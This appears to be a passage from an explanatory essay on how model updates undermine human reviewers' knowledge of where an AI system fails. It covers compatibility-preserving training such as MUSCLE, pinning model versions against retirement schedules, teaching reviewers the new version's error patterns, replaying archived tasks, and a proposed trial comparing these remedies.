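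When errors are rare, such a study also requires many checks. Forty reviewers would handle 33,600 outputs in 42 weekdays, 3,360 of them with the cue. If 1% of outputs were wrong, there would be about 134 errors with the cue and 202 without. Auditing every output with the cue and one in five of the rest would take about 9,400 checks and find roughly 134 errors with the cue and 40 without, divided between the two groups of reviewers. That should be enough to compare how the groups perform on time-zone tasks, but finding which errors they miss among the outputs they skim would require a larger audit.

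## Whether reviewers' knowledge can be kept or rebuilt across updates

Until someone runs that study, developers and teams have to judge remedies for outdated cues on indirect evidence. Some remedies limit how much or how often a system changes. Others help reviewers learn the new version faster or reduce their need to know it well.

### Training against new errors

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its answers get further from the right ones. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for new errors:

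total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old version got right.

For a single case x with right answer y, this is

L_c = L(x, y, h₂) + λ · 1[h₁(x) = y] · L(x, y, h₂),

where the bracketed term is 1 if the old version h₁ was right and 0 if it was wrong. A mistake by the new version h₂ therefore costs 1 + λ times as much where the old version succeeded. The developer chooses λ, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

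Suppose a developer could produce either of two new versions of a model. Out of 1,000 tasks, version A fails on 70, including 45 that the old version got right. Version B fails on 80, but only 20 of those are new errors. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each new error adds a further λ, A's total loss is 70 + 45λ and B's is 80 + 20λ, so B's is lower when λ exceeds 0.4. A reviewer who checks every task the old version failed on and skims the rest lets through 45 errors with A and 20 with B. A newcomer who accepts everything is better off with A, because it makes 70 errors rather than 80. The choice of λ therefore partly determines whether the update favors experienced users or new ones.

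When Bansal and colleagues tried this on three prediction tasks, low weights improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high weights reduced accuracy more. They also tried training the new version to match the old one's probabilities, which worked less well because the old version was less accurate and its confidence estimates were unreliable.

A developer can instead set a limit on the negative flip rate and improve the model within that limit. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adapts this approach to models that learn to decline questions. A limit is easier to explain to customers than a weight. But a limit of 1% across all tasks allows ten new errors per 1,000, and all ten could involve access permissions.

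*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea of compatibility to language models. Companies often fit a general model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, which they have to retrain when the general model changes. MUSCLE further trains the adapter for the new model. This training moves the adapter's probabilities towards the new model's where it predicts the next word of the training text correctly, and towards the old model's where it predicts the wrong word.

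The table shows some of the results, with negative flips as a share of all cases.

| Task and update | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy, MUSCLE | Negative flips, ordinary update | Negative flips, MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a passage, Llama 1 to 2 | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Continuing a passage, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Physical common sense, Llama 1 to 2 | 74.8% | 79.3% | 11.6% | 7.6% |
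| School mathematics, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| School mathematics, Phi 1 to 1.5 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The first row gives the paper's headline figure, a 40% reduction in negative flips. Part of that reduction comes from higher accuracy, since total errors also fell by about a quarter. Of the remaining errors, 30% were on questions the old version had got right, compared with 38% after the ordinary update. A reviewer who knew the old version's failures would therefore meet fewer new errors than after the ordinary update, though three in ten of the errors would still be new to her.

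MUSCLE worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate, which suits frequent small releases. It did little when the new version was much better, and in one case flips became slightly more common. Echterhoff and colleagues also counted changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to cope with a particular mistake. MUSCLE reduced these inconsistencies in the Llama and Vicuna updates they examined. However, it needs training data for each task, and the team did not test it on updates that changed the model's vocabulary, such as the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

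*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, for image classifiers that have to learn additional kinds of object. A classifier gives every label a score and picks the label with the highest. Its margin on an image is the right label's score minus the highest score of any other label. New labels tend to shrink these margins, so the updated classifier gets some images wrong that the old version got right. In a small demonstration, learning to recognise dogs interfered with recognising cats.

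During training, the method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new labels. This makes the new labels easier to get right, so the model has to separate the old ones more clearly. The developer then removes the bonus, and the old labels stay clearly separated. To keep accuracy on the new labels from falling, the model also learns from the old version and from an ordinary new version, with extra weight on the images those versions classify correctly.

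On a dataset with 100 kinds of object, half of them new, negative flips fell from 14.0% to 9.3% of the test images with old labels. On one with 1,000 kinds, they fell from 9.2% to 6.1%. Overall error rates hardly changed. The developer has to train an extra model and find a suitable bonus for each dataset.

Language models have no fixed list of labels, so this method would need changes before it could help most reviewers. It might also help less with coding agents. In the updates that Sheng and Lu studied, the old version's uncertainty predicted flips fairly well on exam questions but often poorly on code, which suggests that many of the lost coding successes were not borderline.

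It is unclear whether any frontier model developer trains its releases this way. Most of the MUSCLE team worked at Apple, but they tested small open models and reported no use in a product. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes a similar objective for alignment, the training that shapes a model's behaviour to people's preferences. The objective combines current preferences with a weighted term that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Such a term could also help keep output cues stable, though it would make unwanted habits harder to remove.

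Customers have limited ways to do this themselves. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and from January 6, 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs. *Beyond Learning* (2026) investigates transplanting parts of one model into another to restore lost abilities without retraining, but someone would first have to notice which ability was missing.

### Staying on an old version

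A team can also delay the update by staying on a pinned version. Anthropic states that it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and that an updated version gets a new ID. Some older Claude models have aliases, which are shorter names that point to the latest snapshot. According to the 2025 wording of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company typically moved an alias within a week of a new snapshot's release. A team that used the alias could therefore have changed versions without meaning to.

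Pinning a model works only until the supplier retires it. The first column of dates comes from the models' identifiers, and the rest from the suppliers' schedules in November 2026.

| Model | Version date | Retirement date | Time available | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
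| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 183 days |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | April 1, 2027 | 17 months | 182 days |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months | 92 days |

According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. Opus 5.5 followed Claude Opus 5 after 60 days, but Opus 5 will remain available until at least July 24, 2027, a year after its release. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised ones such as Codex variants, but previews may get only two weeks. It makes an exception when safety or compliance requires faster retirement. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, and its schedule doesn't include a reason for the shorter period.

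A reviewer could learn much more from a year on one version. In the release-cycle example, the more reliable system was wrong on 4% of time-zone tasks, and its reviewer discovered one error in four. She learned of 0.8 time-zone errors on average in 42 weekdays. In a year of 261 weekdays she would learn of 5.2, probably enough to notice a pattern.

A team that pins a version for a year goes without the improvements in newer ones. The less reliable system in that example was wrong on 5% of outputs. By checking the tenth of outputs that involved time zones, the reviewer could catch 40% of the errors, so she let errors through in 3% of outputs. If an update made her cue worthless, checking a tenth of the outputs would catch only a tenth of the errors. She would still let through no more errors than before if the new version were wrong on 3.3% of outputs or fewer. An update that removes a third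 of the errors can therefore make up for losing a good cue completely. Pinning makes most sense when the new version is only slightly better at the team's own work, or when a few particular errors would be very damaging.

Postponing updates may also make the eventual change larger. If each release kept 90% of its predecessor's error pattern, only about half would remain after six releases. A reviewer who gets prompt feedback might find six small changes easier to follow than one large one. A reviewer who gets little feedback would struggle either way, but with a single update, her team could choose the date and would have to prepare her only once.

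The scaffold can also change while the model is pinned. The faults in Claude Code in 2026 affected people who had not switched models. A team that wants a stable system has to keep its own prompts, tools and settings unchanged too, which may not be entirely within its control. For example, OpenAI is due to shut down its Agent Builder and its service for storing reusable prompts on November 30, 2026.

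Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available as reasons for retiring them. It acknowledges that retirement has drawbacks for users who value particular models and limits research. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity so that they can keep using a model after its shutdown date. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep it for as long as it likes.

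### Teaching reviewers where the new version fails

Developers could tell reviewers what the new cues are. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues doubted that this would always be practical, because updates may come too often for experts to keep retraining and each may bring many changes. They also thought it was often impossible to summarize those changes in a way people could understand. Language models have weakened this last objection, because they can read many errors and describe in plain words what the errors have in common. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Nathan Stringham and colleagues examined how well such descriptions work.

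They judged whether a group of cases was worth teaching by two measures:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / right answers in the group.

The coding agent got 10 of 50 time-zone changes wrong, and 5 of 150 others. The time-zone cue therefore has a coverage of 10/15, or 67% of the errors, and an error ratio of 10/40, or 0.25 wrong changes for each correct one. Stringham and colleagues set the threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, meaning that the model is wrong in at least one of every three cases. The time-zone cue would fall short of this, even though it covers two thirds of the errors. Stringham and colleagues recognise that the right threshold depends on the stakes and that very accurate models may need a lower one.

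The error ratio also leaves out how the model does on everything else, which cue validity takes into account. On one set of exam questions, GPT-3.5-turbo's error ratio exceeded 0.5 in every mathematics subject. A person who used it only for mathematics would have learned to distrust all its answers without learning which were more likely to be wrong.

They then looked for teachable patterns in 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the 49 educational standards they test. GPT-3.5-turbo had five standards above the threshold, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. They left out one standard with 0% accuracy because it would have skewed the results. People have less to memorise for the newer model, but a lesson at the same threshold leaves out 88.8% of its errors.

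Most work isn't labelled by educational standard, so software has to find the patterns in the errors. The team tested four methods on errors whose patterns they already knew, and had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how closely each method's descriptions matched those patterns. They considered descriptions rated 4 detailed enough to teach, but those rated 3 often left out something important.

The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the wrong cases and ask what they shared. Without the models' reasoning, this method scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and subject. A method from an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, which groups similar cases before describing them, scored between 2.4 and 3.1. The simple method scored only 3.0 on GPT-4o's one pattern, so a single pattern was no easier to find than several. A method loses no points for inventing patterns, so a high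 score does not mean that every description is safe to teach.

Mozannar and colleagues then taught people the patterns they had found in GPT-3.5-turbo's errors on exam questions. The teaching did not increase the number of questions that people working with the model answered correctly. Stringham and colleagues suspected that this was partly the wrong thing to measure, because a person may know that the model will fail on a question and still be unable to answer it. They repeated the study with the same patterns but asked people only whether they would use the model for each question.

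Twenty people, recruited from doctoral students in language processing and their friends, judged 20 questions before and after the lesson. Eighteen got better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average improvement was large relative to the differences between people (Cohen's d = 0.88). Participants without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and the others gained 11.

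The study had no comparison group, and people saw the same questions twice, so some of the gain could come from a second attempt. After the lesson, accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. A loosely worded warning can therefore give a reviewer an invalid cue on the first day of a new version.

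Anticipating AI errors better probably helps a programmer more than it helped Mozannar's participants, because when she suspects that a time-zone change is wrong, she can usually work out the dates herself or write a test.

Teaching fits easily into a release cycle, since participants finished the lesson and both rounds of questions within 75 minutes. Collecting the errors takes longer. If a tenth of the outputs involve time zones and the new version gets 4% of those wrong, a team has to check about 2,500 outputs to find ten time-zone errors. One reviewer checking 20 outputs a day would need 125 weekdays, about three times as long as Claude Opus 5 was the newest Opus model.

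### Running the new version on old work

A team can avoid most of that wait by giving the new version tasks from its archive with known correct results. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs before switching. The same method works for other parts of a system. *RAGFlip* (2026) compares results for the same queries before and after a change of retriever, the component that finds documents for a language model.

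For reviewers, the useful result is a breakdown by features they can see. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Archived tasks | Old version's errors | New version's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 involving time zones | 20 | 3 |
| 100 involving access permissions | 2 | 12 |
| 800 others | 28 | 15 |
| Total | 50 | 30 |

A reviewer who saw only the totals would learn that the new version was better. With the breakdown, she would also learn to move her close checks from time zones to access permissions. Switching would let her catch 12 of the 30 errors instead of 3. From daily work alone, she could take weeks or months to notice the increase in permission errors.

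The archive has to include successes as well as failures. People tend to record only failures, but an archive of the old version's 50 errors would contain just two permission tasks. The team would see what the update had fixed but almost nothing it had broken. Each success also needs proper checking before it goes in, because a reviewer may have accepted a wrong output. The team should run each task several times to avoid mistaking run-to-run variation for an effect of the update.

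Reviewers can also practice on archived tasks and get immediate feedback, which they rarely get in their daily work. A reviewer would judge the new version's output on a task a colleague had handled, then learn whether the output was correct. At an error rate of 3%, 100 random outputs would contain only about three errors, so the team would have to add more outputs with errors. The team would also have to tell her the true error rate, or she might become too suspicious of the model's outputs.

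Weather services similarly run a forecast model on past dates and compare the results, called reforecasts, with the weather that followed. If a new model's reforecasts for a valley are regularly two degrees too warm on clear winter nights, the service can correct for this from the model's first day in use. Meteorologists have long weather records to check against, but a software team may have to spend days establishing the right answers for its archive and restore old copies of its code so that the agent faces the original task.

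Replay can also miss weaknesses in the new model. The model may have seen some of the archived solutions in training, which would make it look more reliable than it is. The archive also contains only the kinds of work people gave the old version. If they trust the new one with harder tasks, reviewers can't learn much from the old cases about how it will handle them.

### Checks that don't require knowing the model

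A reviewer can preserve what she knows about time-zone errors by turning her cue into tests. One test might create a weekly meeting, move the date past the end of daylight saving and check the hour. Such a test doesn't depend on anyone's sense of where a model fails, so it is as useful after an update as before, even if she has left the team. The tests take few resources to run, so it hardly matters if the new version no longer makes that mistake.

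But the meeting test won't detect that a report puts late-evening sales on the wrong day. The personal assistant that Wu studied kept passing its tests during most of its silent failures. If the agent writes the tests as well as the code, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. A second model may not be an independent check either, because models often make the same mistakes.

Random checks can catch problems that nobody thought to test for. Suppose the reviewer sees 20 outputs a day, checks the two involving time zones and skims the other 18. If she also checks two of those 18 at random, she will closely examine 84 of them in 42 weekdays. If the error rate among the skimmed outputs rises from 0.67% to 4%, she can expect to find 3.4 errors in her sample instead of 0.6. But if the rise affects only tasks involving access permissions, which come up twice a day, her sample will include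 about nine of them, and she will probably find no errors in those. Random checks are therefore better at revealing a general decline than a new weakness in one kind of task, and replay is more suitable for finding such a weakness.

The system could also state how confident it is in each answer. If those statements were accurate, a reviewer would need to remember much less about each version. Bansal and colleagues recommend this alongside compatible updates, but warn that models' stated confidence is often unreliable. An update can also change how reliable the stated confidence is, so a team would have to test it again after each update.

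### A trial of the remedies

These remedies can be combined, but a trial should first show what each contributes. A company could recruit 200 reviewers who had used one version for at least two months and divide them at random into five groups of 40. One group would stay on the old version. The other four would switch on the same day, after an hour's preparation:

- The first would hear only that the model had changed, and spend the hour on ordinary reviews.
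- The second would study descriptions of the new version's failures.
- The third would practise on archived tasks and see the right answer after each.
- The fourth would learn to use a set of tests and a schedule of random checks.

To measure how many errors reviewers miss, the researchers would set aside 1,000 archived tasks that nobody had used for preparation. They would run each version on these tasks, check all the outputs in advance and mix five a day into each reviewer's normal work. At an error rate of 5%, each group would see about 420 wrong outputs in 42 weekdays. This should be enough to distinguish a group that misses 60% of errors from one that misses 50%, unless individual reviewers differ greatly.

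The researchers would also record the time spent checking, because a group could catch more errors by working more slowly. They would ask reviewers to predict which tasks the system would get wrong, to distinguish knowing where it fails from being able to spot a failure. The group on the old version would need to stay in the trial until it had switched too. Otherwise, the trial would measure the benefits of waiting but not the drawbacks of a larger change between versions.

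Training for compatibility needs a separate trial, because few companies can retrain the model they use. Researchers could make two updated versions of the same open-weight model, one trained in the ordinary way and one with a penalty for new errors, with equal overall accuracy. Experienced reviewers and newcomers would each work with one of the versions. If the penalty protects what reviewers have learned, experienced reviewers should miss fewer errors with the version trained with the penalty, while newcomers should do about equally well with both.
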